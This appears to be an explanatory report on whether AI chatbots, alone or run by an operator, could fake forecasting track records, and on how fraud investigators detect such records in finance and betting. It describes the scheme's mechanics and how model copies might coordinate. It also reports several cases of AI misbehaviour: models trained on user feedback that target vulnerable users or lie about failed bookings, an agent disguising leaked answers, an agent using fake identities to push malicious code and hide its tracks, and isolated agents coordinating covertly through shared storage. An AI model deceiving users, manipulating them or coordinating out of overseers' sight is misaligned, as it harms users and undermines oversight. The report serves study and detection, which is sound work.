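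Advice matched to each client's appetite for risk can also create an apparent track record. Suppose the chatbot tells a bold client to put 70% of their savings into stocks and a cautious one 40%. If stocks rise by 20% and the rest earns nothing, the first client gains 14% and the second gains 8%. The bold client may credit the chatbot with foresight, although it had only followed their preference. If stocks fall, the cautious client loses less and could make the same mistake.

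### What the remaining users have seen

A system can look more accurate than it is when users leave after a mistake, even if its answers never vary or flatter anyone. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot a question, and it answers 60 of them correctly. Those 60 stay, but half of the 40 who get a wrong answer leave. Of the 80 people who remain, 60 saw a correct answer, so the chatbot looks 75% accurate to this group.

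More generally, let a be the chance that an answer is right and q the chance that a user leaves after a wrong one. A share a of users see a correct answer and stay. Another (1 − a)(1 − q) see an error and stay anyway. The accuracy that surviving users have seen is therefore

a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − q)).

The denominator is the share of users who stay after each question, 80% in the example. After five questions, about a third of users (0.8^5) remain. They have still seen 75% accuracy on average, because the same selection happens at every question. About 24% of them have seen five correct answers, compared with 8% if nobody had left, but the next answer they get still has a 60% chance of being right.

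| Chance of leaving after an error | Accuracy seen, if 60% of answers are right | Users left after five questions | Accuracy seen, if 90% of answers are right | Users left after five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 25% | 67% | 59% | 92% | 88% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% | 95% | 77% |
| 75% | 86% | 17% | 97% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% | 8% | 100% | 59% |

People also leave for other reasons, such as the price. Those departures don't affect the accuracy that survivors have seen, as long as they are equally common after right and wrong answers. But if people often leave because they got what they needed, the gap will shrink and could reverse.

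The formula also assumes that the chatbot is equally accurate for everyone, which may make the survivors look more mistaken than they are. Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time on the subjects half of the users ask about, and 30% of the time on the subjects the other half ask about. Its overall accuracy is still 60%. If users have a 50% chance of leaving after each error, about 87% of those who remain after five questions come from the first group. These survivors have seen 88% accuracy and can expect 82% in future. Their good opinion of the chatbot is mostly deserved, because the users it served badly tended to leave.

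### Do people leave after errors?

The evidence on whether users leave after a wrong answer is mixed. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from two AI tools that help scientists search the literature. First-time users who ran into an error had a 10% chance of returning, compared with 53% for those whose first attempt worked. If wrong answers had the same effect, a system that was right 60% of the time would have been right for 89% of the users who came back after one question. But the paper describes these errors as "catastrophic", which suggests that the tool failed to work at all. Users notice that immediately, whereas they might not find out that a forecast was wrong for weeks.

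Undergraduates in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) were more patient and kept going after breakdowns. One continued through 141 turns of errors while testing different versions of some code. Programming may encourage this persistence because a student can correct faulty code and try again, whereas nobody can correct a forecast after the event. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced users often said they had given up on a conversation, partly because they didn't know they could give feedback.

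None of these studies measured what people do after a forecast fails, so the 50% in the example is only an illustration. The true figure also depends on whether users learn that a forecast was wrong. Without feedback, as in some of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, they would have no reason to leave.

### Training on users' approval

Providers can train their models further on thumbs-up ratings or data on who keeps using a product. This might reward a false track record without anyone intending it. Cheng and Reshidi note that OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025 after finding it sycophantic, and that the company attributed the sycophancy partly to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback.

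Rewarding a model for keeping users wouldn't by itself teach it to give different users opposite predictions. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and half of the users who get a wrong prediction leave. If the model tells everyone "yes", it keeps either all of its users or half of them, an average of 75%. If it tells half of them "yes" and half "no", it always keeps 75%. If the event has a 60% chance, telling everyone "yes" keeps 80% on average, while splitting the predictions still keeps 75%. Training that scores each conversation separately should therefore favour giving everyone the likelier answer. Splitting only makes the number of users steadier, which might appeal to a business but earns the model no extra reward.

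Immediate ratings create a different incentive. A user who hopes for a rate cut can reward a confident "yes" before the bank decides, and a user who hopes for no change can reward a "no". The model then learns to agree with both and, as a side effect, gives them opposite predictions. If the provider also collects ratings after the results are known, most will come from the remaining users, who have seen an unusually good record.

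*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that this kind of training can teach a model to treat some users differently. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as wanting to take drugs. Some rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Every copy of the model had learned the same rule, so the copies didn't need to communicate.

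Another experiment was closer to the problem with forecasts, because users gave their ratings without knowing the truth. The chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed these changes in behaviour. For the model that had learned to target 2% of users, the scores were no different from before training.

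These experiments involved no real users, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also mostly rewarded the model for one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. A false track record takes many exchanges over days or weeks, so it would probably be harder for a model to learn than flattery. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer periods improve.

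Cheng and Reshidi have since argued that a company could have a reason to slant answers even if agreement earned no reward. In their mathematical model, the company wants users to believe that its AI system is as reliable on their subject as on those it advertises, because users who stop believing this will leave. Truthful answers are never the company's best policy in this model. If users check every answer equally often, the company does best when the system exaggerates, because a better-informed source would depart further from what the user expected. If users check surprising answers much more often, the company does best when the system moves at least some answers towards the user's beliefs. This theory about incentives doesn't show that any company has trained an AI system this way.

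Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign that competition is making models more sycophantic. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Their participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. But they gave these ratings straight after each decision, so the ratings don't show how users would judge a chatbot once they knew whether its predictions had come true.

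## Whether separate instances could coordinate on purpose

A false track record can form without anyone intending it, but a deliberate split-prediction scheme requires an uncertain event, a way to give different users different predictions, knowledge of which users have seen only successes, a later use for those users' trust, and a motive.

Events are easy to find, because people ask chatbots about elections, football matches and share prices, and the results often come out within days or weeks. The users don't need to ask about the same event. A swindler with a mailing list needs a common event to split the list exactly in half, but if each prediction is a coin toss, a user's chance of a perfect record is the same whichever events they ask about.

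### Dividing the users without communicating

If each instance chose "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin, without knowing that any others existed, the average number of perfect records would be the same as if the instances had coordinated to tell half the users "yes" and the other half "no". However, tossing coins might produce no perfect records at all. For 1,024 users and ten events, the probability of that is (1,023/1,024)^1,024, or about 37%.

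| Users at the start | Perfect records from a planned split | Usual range from independent guesses | Chance that independent guesses leave none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 9 or 10 | 4 to 16 | about 1 in 17,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 976 or 977 | 915 to 1,040 | practically zero |

Planning therefore helps someone with a short mailing list but adds almost nothing for a chatbot with a million users. An exactly even split might also be easier to spot in pooled data than a rough one.

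Game theory supports the same conclusion. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which two players win only if they choose different answers from the same n options. A player who chooses uniformly at random wins (n − 1)/n of the time whatever the other player does, or half the time with two options, and no other strategy guarantees more. Two copies of a model could do better only if something distinguished them, such as names they could use to decide who takes which side. But a split-prediction scheme only needs plenty of users on each side, so it doesn't matter whether any particular pair of users hears different answers.

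The answers needn't split evenly, either. Even if 80% of users get the same answer each time, hundreds in a million can still see a perfect record. The scheme would fail only if the model favoured one answer very strongly.

### Whether models can choose at random

Some models do favour one answer that strongly. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models asked to simulate a fair coin toss came close to an even split in one language but collapsed onto one side in another. Asked to pick a whole number between −10 and 10, Qwen-3.6 chose almost evenly in both languages. Such a model could simulate a fair coin toss by treating positive numbers as "yes" and negative ones as "no". *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) offers a prompting method for reducing bias in coin tosses, so a model's first attempt may understate what it can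 do.

Ballestero and colleagues also found that copies of a model could give different answers more often than they did, but needed someone to suggest how. When the researchers simply told the models to give a different answer from another player, two copies of the same model matched 26% of the time. This fell to 12% when the researchers asked them to list up to 100 valid answers to the question, such as names of cities, and then pick one at random.

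An instance could also manage without randomness by basing its prediction on an arbitrary feature of the conversation, such as whether the user's first message has an even number of words. Users write different messages, so a fixed rule would give some users one prediction and others another. The instances wouldn't have to use the same rule.

### What copies have in common

Separate instances of one model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Their conversations may also share features, such as the date or a news story. Some instances can use stored memory or the same files and tools, and those working for the same operator receive that operator's instructions.

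The main experiment by Ballestero and colleagues tested how far identical weights alone lead copies of a model to make the same choice. They asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States 12 open-ended questions, such as "name any city in the world". Some were free to give any valid answer. Others learned they would get a reward only if their answer matched another player's, or only if it differed. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

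| Instruction | Two copies of one model | Two models chosen from the 16 | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match the other player | 72% | 52% | 31% |
| Differ from the other player | 27% | 8% | 4% |

Copies of the same model were much better than people at giving matching answers and much worse at giving different ones. When trying to differ, they often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure answer. Results varied widely between models. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 told to differ gave the same answer only 11% of the time, while two copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy of itself improved its results by only about 2 percentage points.

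Ballestero and colleagues collected these answers in November 2025, so the models are now at least a year old. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues tested more than 20 models on similar matching games and also found that they often did as well as people or better. Models from the same family matched more often. More reasoning didn't help, and after long deliberation GPT-oss-120B often picked the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled. The models seem to coordinate because they are alike, not because they are good at predicting what another player will do.

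This similarity would hinder the scheme while the instances were making predictions, because too many users would receive the same prediction. It could help at the end if the aim was to give every convinced user the same advice, such as to buy a particular share.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Theory of Scene* that common features of the input can also help copies divide up work. In one of their games, two copies of a model had to collect coloured balls without exchanging messages, and if both chose the same ball in the same turn, neither got it. Labelling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help by itself. With the randomness in their answers turned off, they kept choosing the same ball and never finished. The researchers then gave the agents a procedure for dividing the task based on what they could both see and taking the part their label implied. Across several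 versions of the game, agents using this procedure succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other's moves.

Copies can arrive at the same division of work without communicating. But the agents that did this followed a procedure someone else had written, and they could see after each turn whether it had worked. An instance answering one member of the public has no such procedure and can't see what the other instances did.

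### Knowing who saw the streak

Identifying the users who have seen a perfect record is harder than creating one. Suppose a chatbot with a million users has guessed the outcomes of ten events and now wants to exploit the trust it has earned. If it can't tell users apart, it must make its final request to all of them, and about 999,000 will have seen at least one prediction fail.

Stored memory can solve this problem by letting an instance count the successes and failures its own user has seen. The instances don't need a central ledger if each one follows a rule such as "ask for more when this user has seen five successes and no failures". Training that taught the rule to one copy would teach it to all of them, just as every copy in the experiments by Williams and colleagues learned to target the same few users. No published experiment has shown a model using memory to pick out people who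 have had a lucky streak.

A file or website that many instances can write to would be a more powerful link, because it could hold a record covering every user. Agents that carry out tasks often have access to one, but ordinary chatbot conversations don't. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another used an internal store of software packages as a message board and organised a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face. In May and June, other agents made about 17,000 edits to a German public wiki, mainly to help each other with their tasks, although their developers hadn't meant them to write anything on the internet.

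Tan and colleagues built a small version of the wiki to see how readily copies would find each other. They gave between 2 and 128 copies of a model the same four-question quiz. Each copy's private notes contained the answers to two of the questions, which the researchers had made up so that no copy could know them from training. All the copies could read and edit the wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find another's note only by guessing the page's exact title. The researchers told the copies not to share answers and didn't mention that the other players were copies.

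The researchers measured how often a copy that lacked an answer got it from another copy's page. The average across five models was 17% with 2 copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128.

Much of the increase comes from group size alone. Suppose a copy looks for an answer under a certain title, and each copy that knows the answer has a 10% chance of having posted it there. If h copies know the answer, the chance of finding it is 1 − 0.9^h, which is 10% for one copy and 57% for eight. A bigger group therefore breaks the rule more often even if no copy behaves differently. Calculations like this, based on how pairs behaved, predicted the results for groups of up to 16 copies to within about 2 percentage points. In larger groups, most models shared more than predicted. One reason was that copies of Gemma 3 27B became more willing to post after reading a page where many others had already posted.

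The rate also varied widely between models. With 128 copies, it ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. In groups of 16, Claude Opus 4.6 never passed on answers when the rule forbade it, but did so 55% of the time when the researchers removed the rule. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never did so, with or without the rule. More capable models weren't more likely to share answers, which suggests that sharing is a habit of particular models. But the researchers tested large groups only with fairly small open models, so nobody knows what 128 copies of a leading model would do.

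Agents that can write to a shared location could therefore keep a record of users, and some have already organised themselves in more demanding ways. In both the incidents and the experiment, the agents helped each other with a task, but there is no sign that they recorded which people had come to trust them.

### Why a model would want to

Trust is useful to a model only if the user can give it something in return, such as access to an email account or approval of a plan the user hasn't checked. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, advisers needed to give only four correct answers before they could talk most people out of something they knew. So the trust could well be worth having, but there is usually an easier way to get it.

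Suppose a model can predict events with 75% accuracy, and a million users each ask it about ten different ones. If it always gives its best forecast, about 56,000 users will see ten correct answers in a row, compared with about 977 if it tosses a coin for each answer. An instance that wanted only to impress its own user would therefore never answer by coin toss.

Splitting makes more sense when everyone asks about the same ten events. If the model gives everyone its best forecast, there is about a 6% chance that all million users will see a perfect record; otherwise none will. Splitting makes it almost certain that some will. Splitting also makes sense when the model can't predict an event at all, as with next week's share prices. An honest model would have to give a probability of 50% and would gain no reputation, although a run of successes looks most impressive on these events. In both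 cases, the instance would have to put the total number of convinced users ahead of the user it is talking to.

Researchers have not found a model with an aim like that. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, covers some of the model's worst behaviour in testing. An early version accidentally saw answers it wasn't supposed to use. It submitted the leaked value with a deliberately widened uncertainty range so that the answer wouldn't look suspiciously precise. Adjusting stated confidence to manage how others judge it is one part of building a false track record. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that such behaviour came from trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and not from a hidden goal. The final version didn't repeat this behaviour.

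Tests for hidden goals can also miss worrying behaviour. According to *Section 4a* of the same summary, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the model before letting staff use it as an agent. The tests found no coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only when staff began using the model.

### Fake accounts in a security test

The clearest case of a model faking evidence to win someone's trust occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone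 publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that such actions affected real people and organisations in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The conditions were unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off safeguards against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route, but the behaviour occurred in other runs too.

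The agent manufactured support by making one source look like several independent people, all speaking to the same maintainer. A split prediction works differently, since it involves making forecasts and dividing people into groups. The agent did neither, so the incident is no evidence that a model would do either.

It does show that a recent model can work over many steps to win a stranger's trust dishonestly, without being told to deceive anyone. AISI attributes this to the agent trying to complete its task. Separate runs also became linked, though nobody had planned it. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

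*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by AISI researchers, suggests that asking a model about its intentions may not be much use. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With more of this information, Mythos 5 was more likely to say, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often. Most of the other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected that its behaviour was being tested. A model that denies it would mislead its users might therefore still mislead them during a long task.

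### How plausible is it?

Someone worried about deliberate coordination could argue that most of the scheme takes no effort. Copies of a model have the same dispositions, so a tendency to bluff with predictions and then exploit the users for whom they come true would appear in all of them, without any messages for a monitor to intercept. With a million users, some are bound to see a perfect record, and none of them can see the conversations in which the predictions failed. Each instance can use memory to identify the users who have seen a perfect record. After the AISI incident, it is also hard to argue that models won't deceive strangers to get something done.

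A sceptic can reply that the scheme is a poor way to earn trust, since honest forecasting convinces more people whenever the model has any skill. For each user who has seen ten correct predictions, another 1,023 users of the same product have seen at least one fail. Unlike a postal swindler, a chatbot can't disappear after disappointing them. Users can also compare answers. If five friends ask the same yes/no question and each instance picks its answer by coin toss, there is a 94% chance that the friends won't all get the same answer. They may attribute this to the ordinary variation in a model's answers, but they are unlikely to keep believing that the chatbot can predict the future.

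The best sceptical argument is that no one has shown that a model has a goal that would make such coordination worthwhile. The worst known behaviour came from agents pursuing tasks people had given them, usually over hours or days. A chatbot that spent weeks building trust across a million conversations to use later would be doing something quite different.

The sceptic currently has the better argument about ordinary chatbots, but a weaker one about a single agent with a sales target. Suppose a company tells an agent to sell as many subscriptions to a tips newsletter as it can, and gives it the mailing list and the results of past campaigns. The agent writes all the emails, so it already has a record of who received which prediction and doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. Sending different predictions to different readers would be a dishonest shortcut to an assigned goal, which is how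 AISI and Anthropic describe the misconduct they found. Nobody appears to have tested whether an agent would do this.

### When an operator runs the scheme

The doubts about motive disappear if an operator runs the scheme to make money. The operator can meet the other requirements with an ordinary customer database, then offer an expensive subscription only to customers who have seen nothing but successes. Because it can split its customers exactly, even a small firm can avoid the risk that no customer sees a perfect record, and the model doesn't need to be good at choosing at random.

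The operator could do all this by email, as Brown did. A model can also converse with customers, and conversation made a source with a perfect record far more persuasive in one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The operator could also instruct the model to remind customers of past successes, and the reminder would be true for every customer who received it.

The sceptic's point about reputation is also weaker here, because a small firm can sell the same service under several names, so customers who saw it fail under one name may try it again under another. Training the model to be more honest wouldn't necessarily help, because each instance would be accurately passing on what the operator told it.

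## How investigators detect manufactured track records in finance and betting

An operator who ran a split-prediction scheme through an AI model would be updating an old kind of fraud. Betting tipsters, fund companies and investment advisers have shown customers the flattering part of a record and hidden the rest. When investigators caught them, it was usually because someone could see more than one customer's records.

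### Tipsters who pick both sides

In 1989 an American betting-tip service called the Lombardi Sports Wire wrote to one group of customers that Pittsburgh would easily beat Notre Dame and told another group the reverse, according to Sports Illustrated's *1-900-RIPOFFS* (1991). People in the trade called this "double-siding", and it guaranteed that some customers would be satisfied and return. Each letter looked like an ordinary confident tip, so only someone who had both could see the trick.

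The letters prove a split over one game, but not that the firm split the winners again. BloombergQuint's *I Used a Handicapping Service to Bet on Sports* describes the repeated version as a common scam but does not link it to a named firm. There appears to be no publicly known prosecution for it, so the evidence for the full scheme comes more from stories than from court records.

Prosecutors have convicted tipsters for simpler lies than split predictions. The U.S. Department of Justice obtained a guilty plea from Cory Zeidman, who helped run a business that falsely claimed to have inside information. In an Atlanta case that Sports Illustrated describes, 12 people were convicted after a tip service promised to refund losing bets and then demanded more money. Report Fraud's *Betting fraud*, a British police guide, likewise warns about claims of inside information and "foolproof" systems but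 doesn't mention split predictions.

The full scheme may be rare or just hard to catch. A prosecutor can disprove a claim of inside information with one customer's phone call, but proving a split takes records from several customers. Many of the American gamblers were also betting illegally and did not want to talk to the authorities.

Independent scoring exposed some tipsters without any complaints from customers. In September 1991 Stu Feiner, who owned several tip services, agreed to give Sports Illustrated all his picks for four weeks. He got 19 right and 32 wrong. During that time, the magazine's reporters phoned his sales line anonymously. After a week when Feiner got 3 right and 11 wrong, a salesman told them Feiner had gone three for three. Feiner later advertised a "documented" record of 9–3, which he said came from the week before the magazine started recording his picks.

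A bettor who risks $110 to win $100 needs to win 110 bets out of 210, or 52.4%, to break even. Feiner won 37% of his 51 picks. That is too few picks to show that he was worse than a guesser, because someone flipping a coin would do as badly about 5% of the time. But a tipster who picked 75% winners, as many claimed to, would do that badly less than once in a million tries. A short record, if complete, can therefore disprove an exaggerated claim even when it is much too short to measure a small amount of skill.

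The scorer also has to be independent. Sports Illustrated considered only a few of the dozens of supposed monitoring services legitimate. One tipster advertised a top rating from a "monitoring service" owned by a company he was affiliated with.

### Funds that start in private

A fund company can manufacture a track record without giving anyone a false prediction. In a practice called incubation, it starts several funds with its own money and runs them privately. It later opens the best performers to the public and closes the others. Richard Evans, a finance professor who studied the practice, explains in the Darden School of Business's *Watch out for fairy tale returns*, "You take 10 funds, one is going to hit."

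Suppose ten funds are run without skill, and each one's yearly return differs from the market's by a random amount, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will beat the market by about 15 points in one year. Over three years, the best will be ahead by about 9 points a year. An investor who sees only that fund cannot know about the other nine.

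Evans came across incubation as a doctoral student, when he phoned a company to ask about a fund with fantastic returns that wasn't open to investors. The failed funds were harder to study because most had never appeared in commercial databases. But funds registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to file reports there, so records of the failed ones survived.

In *Does Alpha Really Matter?*, Evans (2009) reconstructed the full set of funds, including those that failed. He looked for funds that had entered two databases well after they started, a sign that someone had filled in their earlier returns afterwards. He then checked that the fund company had owned more than 25% of the fund during that delay. To find the failures, he searched the same companies' SEC filings for funds that had closed while the company was still a main shareholder.

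The funds that companies opened to the public had returned over 13 percentage points a year more than those they closed. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Evans adjusted for risk by subtracting the return that a fund's exposure to the market and similar factors would explain. The funds that were opened had probably taken risks that happened to pay off.

*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) compared incubated funds with other funds between 1996 and 2005. Companies had incubated almost 25% of new funds. During incubation, these funds outperformed the others by 3.5% after adjusting for risk, and they attracted more money when they opened to the public. Their performance advantage then disappeared.

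The study also found that researchers can remove the bias from the data by ignoring a fund's returns from before it had a ticker, the short code that identifies it to investors. *Investor preference for skewness and the incubation of mutual funds* (Gibson and Finke, 2014) used the ticker date to detect incubation. It counted a fund as incubated if it had waited at least 12 months for a ticker, which identified 389 of 1,698 American share funds, or 23%. The test takes little work, but it can find only the funds that a company eventually opened to the public, so investigators still need filings to find the ones it abandoned.

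An incubated fund's returns may fail to last because the fund was small, as well as because it was lucky. The Van Kampen Growth Fund returned nearly 62% in incubation, when it usually held no more than $380,000. According to Financial Planning's *Fund Lawyers Mull Adequate Disclosure*, the SEC found that over half of that return came from 31 sought-after new share issues. A few such shares can raise a tiny fund's return far more than a large one's, so investors could not expect the return, though real, to continue as the fund grew.

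American rules did not prevent this. *Star Creation*, a law review article, objected that the SEC barred companies from advertising a fund's results from before its registration but let them incubate registered funds without telling investors about the ones that failed. Evans found that some managers who incubated funds later moved to hedge funds and other private vehicles, which generally disclose less.

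### Trades assigned after the result

An investment adviser can buy shares for many clients in one block and divide them among the accounts afterwards. In what regulators call cherry-picking, the adviser waits to see which way the price moves, then assigns the winning trades to a favoured account and the losing ones to everybody else.

*SEC charges Caris Investment Partners in alleged cherry-picking scheme* (Romero, 2026) describes a complaint that the SEC filed in October 2026 against a Californian firm and its owner, who was its only employee. The SEC alleges that between December 2023 and April 2024, about 95.8% of the block trades he assigned to his own account were profitable, compared with 14.9% of those he assigned to clients. His account made about $158,000 in first-day profits, while 16 client accounts lost about $144,000. The SEC puts the odds of this happening by chance at less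 than one in a million. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A smaller example shows where such odds come from. Suppose an adviser makes 20 trades of equal size, 10 of them profitable, and assigns 10 of the 20 to his own account. He can choose those 10 in 184,756 ways. If he chooses without regard to the results, all of them are equally likely, and only one gives him all 10 winners.

| Winning trades among the adviser's 10 | Chance of at least that many, if results play no part |
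|---|---|
| 6 | 33% |
| 7 | 8.9% |
| 8 | 1.2% |
| 9 | about 1 in 1,800 |
| 10 | about 1 in 185,000 |

If 12 of 24 trades are winners, the chance of getting all 12 by picking 12 trades at random is about 1 in 2.7 million, so this kind of fraud can become statistically obvious quickly.

Real trades differ in size and profit, which makes the possible assignments hard to count by hand, so investigators can use a simulation instead. They keep the real trades and their results, randomly assign the trades to accounts many times, and record how well the adviser's account does each time. They then count how often a random assignment favoured the adviser at least as much as the real one did.

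The SEC (2015) used a simulation in its case against Mark Welhouse, a Wisconsin adviser. His own trades in options on a particular fund had gained an average of 6.28% on the first day, while his clients' had lost 5.05%. SEC staff ran the simulation a million times and concluded that luck could not explain the difference. In what appears to be the same case, JD Supra reports the SEC's estimate of the probability as less than one in a trillion. A million runs are too few to produce that figure by counting alone. If none of a million random assignments matches the real one, the chance could still be as high as about 3 in a million, at the 95% confidence level. Any smaller estimate depends on an assumption about results the simulation never reached, although either number would rule out luck here.

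Each number is the chance of seeing the pattern if results had played no part in the assignments, not the probability that the adviser is innocent. An honest adviser might have another reason for treating accounts differently. For example, he might take quick, risky trades himself and buy shares for his clients to keep. That would not easily explain one example in the Caris complaint. According to the SEC, on one day in March 2024 the owner bought 1,000 shares in the chemical company Albemarle at about $112.09 and another 1,000 at about $106.70. The more expensive shares went to clients and the cheaper ones to his own account, which sold them that day at about $109.85.

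The clients could hardly have noticed, because the losses averaged about $9,000 per account and a client who saw only their own account would just have seen some bad trades. The firm's broker could see all the accounts. In April 2024 one of the broker's employees asked the firm's owner for evidence that he had recorded the allocations before he knew the results, and he replied that he had none. The firm's brochure had promised a written allocation before every order. If he had kept that promise, anyone could have compared the written allocations with the actual ones, without any statistics.

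In the Welhouse case, the SEC itself looked for the fraud, using trading data from firms that hold accounts for many advisers and their clients. DLA Piper's *SEC targets investment adviser cherry picking* (2025) lists a delay between a trade and its allocation as a key warning sign. The delay is useful because an investigator can measure it before working out who profited.

A case against World Tree Financial tested this kind of evidence in court. FindLaw's copy of the appeal judgment shows that the broker Charles Schwab began investigating in 2015, after its surveillance team noticed suspicious allocations. The firm's principals said they considered clients' available cash and objectives when allocating trades. 600 Camp's *Fruits of Fraud* (2022) explains that the SEC's expert compared three groups of accounts, keeping one client and his business separate from the other clients. The firm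 had favoured some clients as well as its own principals, so averaging all the clients together would have hidden part of the difference. The trial judge found that the firm had cherry-picked trades, and the appeal court upheld the judgment in an opinion by Higginson (2022).

Other cases have ended less clearly. The SEC accused Ken Leech, a bond manager at Western Asset Management, of directing hundreds of millions of dollars in first-day gains to favoured portfolios. Morningstar's *Storied Bond Trader Ken Leech Makes His Last Trade* reports that prosecutors dropped five criminal charges over the alleged scheme in June 2026, when he pleaded guilty to obstructing the SEC's investigation. Asset Servicing Times' *US SEC passes final judgment on cherry-picking allocation scheme case* reports that he also agreed to pay the SEC $3 million without admitting its allegations. His former employer agreed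 to a $100 million penalty, according to Private Banker International, after the SEC said the firm had failed to take reasonable steps to detect and prevent the conduct. An unusual pattern can be enough to start an investigation or get a settlement, but intent is harder to prove.

### Rules against showing only the winners

Some rules try to prevent selective records by making firms report on all similar accounts together. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, maintains a voluntary code called the Global Investment Performance Standards. Under the 2020 edition, a firm that follows the code must put every fee-paying account it has discretion to manage into at least one composite, a group of accounts with a similar strategy. It then reports the composite's return.

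Suppose a firm manages ten accounts of equal size with the same strategy. Three gained 20% last year and seven lost 5%. The composite's return is 2.5%, even if the firm would rather advertise the 20%. If clients with losses leave, their accounts stay in the composite's history for the period the firm managed them. The firm also can't redefine a composite retroactively or move accounts between composites just because of how they performed. If a composite has at least six accounts for the full year, the firm must report how widely those accounts' returns varied, which may reveal a few suspiciously lucky accounts even when the average looks normal.

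The code makes outside verification optional and doesn't require firms to include accounts that pay no fees, so a firm could still use its own money to try ten strategies and then offer clients only the one that worked.

The SEC adopted its marketing rule in 2020 and has required registered investment advisers to comply with it since November 2022. An adviser who advertises the results of accounts similar to the service on offer must include all such accounts, unless leaving some out neither makes the results materially higher nor changes the time periods that the rule requires. An adviser who shows the results of a few investments from a portfolio must also provide the whole portfolio's results, or offer to. Mutual fund advertisements come under separate rules, so the marketing rule doesn't settle the complaint in *Star Creation*.

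All these rules depend on how a firm defines "similar". An adviser with many slightly different strategies has some freedom to choose which accounts to group together, so an examiner has to check that the grouping makes sense.

### What carries over to AI systems

The financial cases suggest that a trustworthy record should cover all the accounts, and that the claims or allocations in it should be fixed before anyone knows the results. A cherry-picker assigns trades after the results are known, so a reliable record of when each trade was allocated would expose the fraud. In a split-prediction scheme, every prediction is made before the event, so a dated copy of one customer's predictions would only make the false record more convincing. Investigators need the other customers' predictions as well to expose the scheme.

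The statistical test can't be applied directly to chatbots either. It detects cherry-picking because one account does far better than it would under random assignment. A chatbot that guesses produces only as many perfect records as expected by chance, so a test for too many lucky users would find nothing wrong. Investigators would need to compare what the chatbot told different users about the same event, or examine how it treated the lucky users afterwards.

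Regulators have so far concentrated on cruder frauds involving AI. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission warns of trading programs that supposedly win 100% of the time. Its main example is Mirror Trading International, which promised returns of at least 10% a month from a trading bot and took more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people. Very little trading took place, and the founder made up customer accounts and balances. FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Investment Fraud*, a joint warning with the SEC and state and provincial regulators, tells investors to distrust systems that "can't lose" and not to rely solely on AI-generated information, including chatbot conversations. Neither warning describes an AI system that gives different customers different predictions. The advice to check a seller's registration or the age of its website could expose an impostor,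 but a registered firm with an old website could still give customers conflicting predictions.

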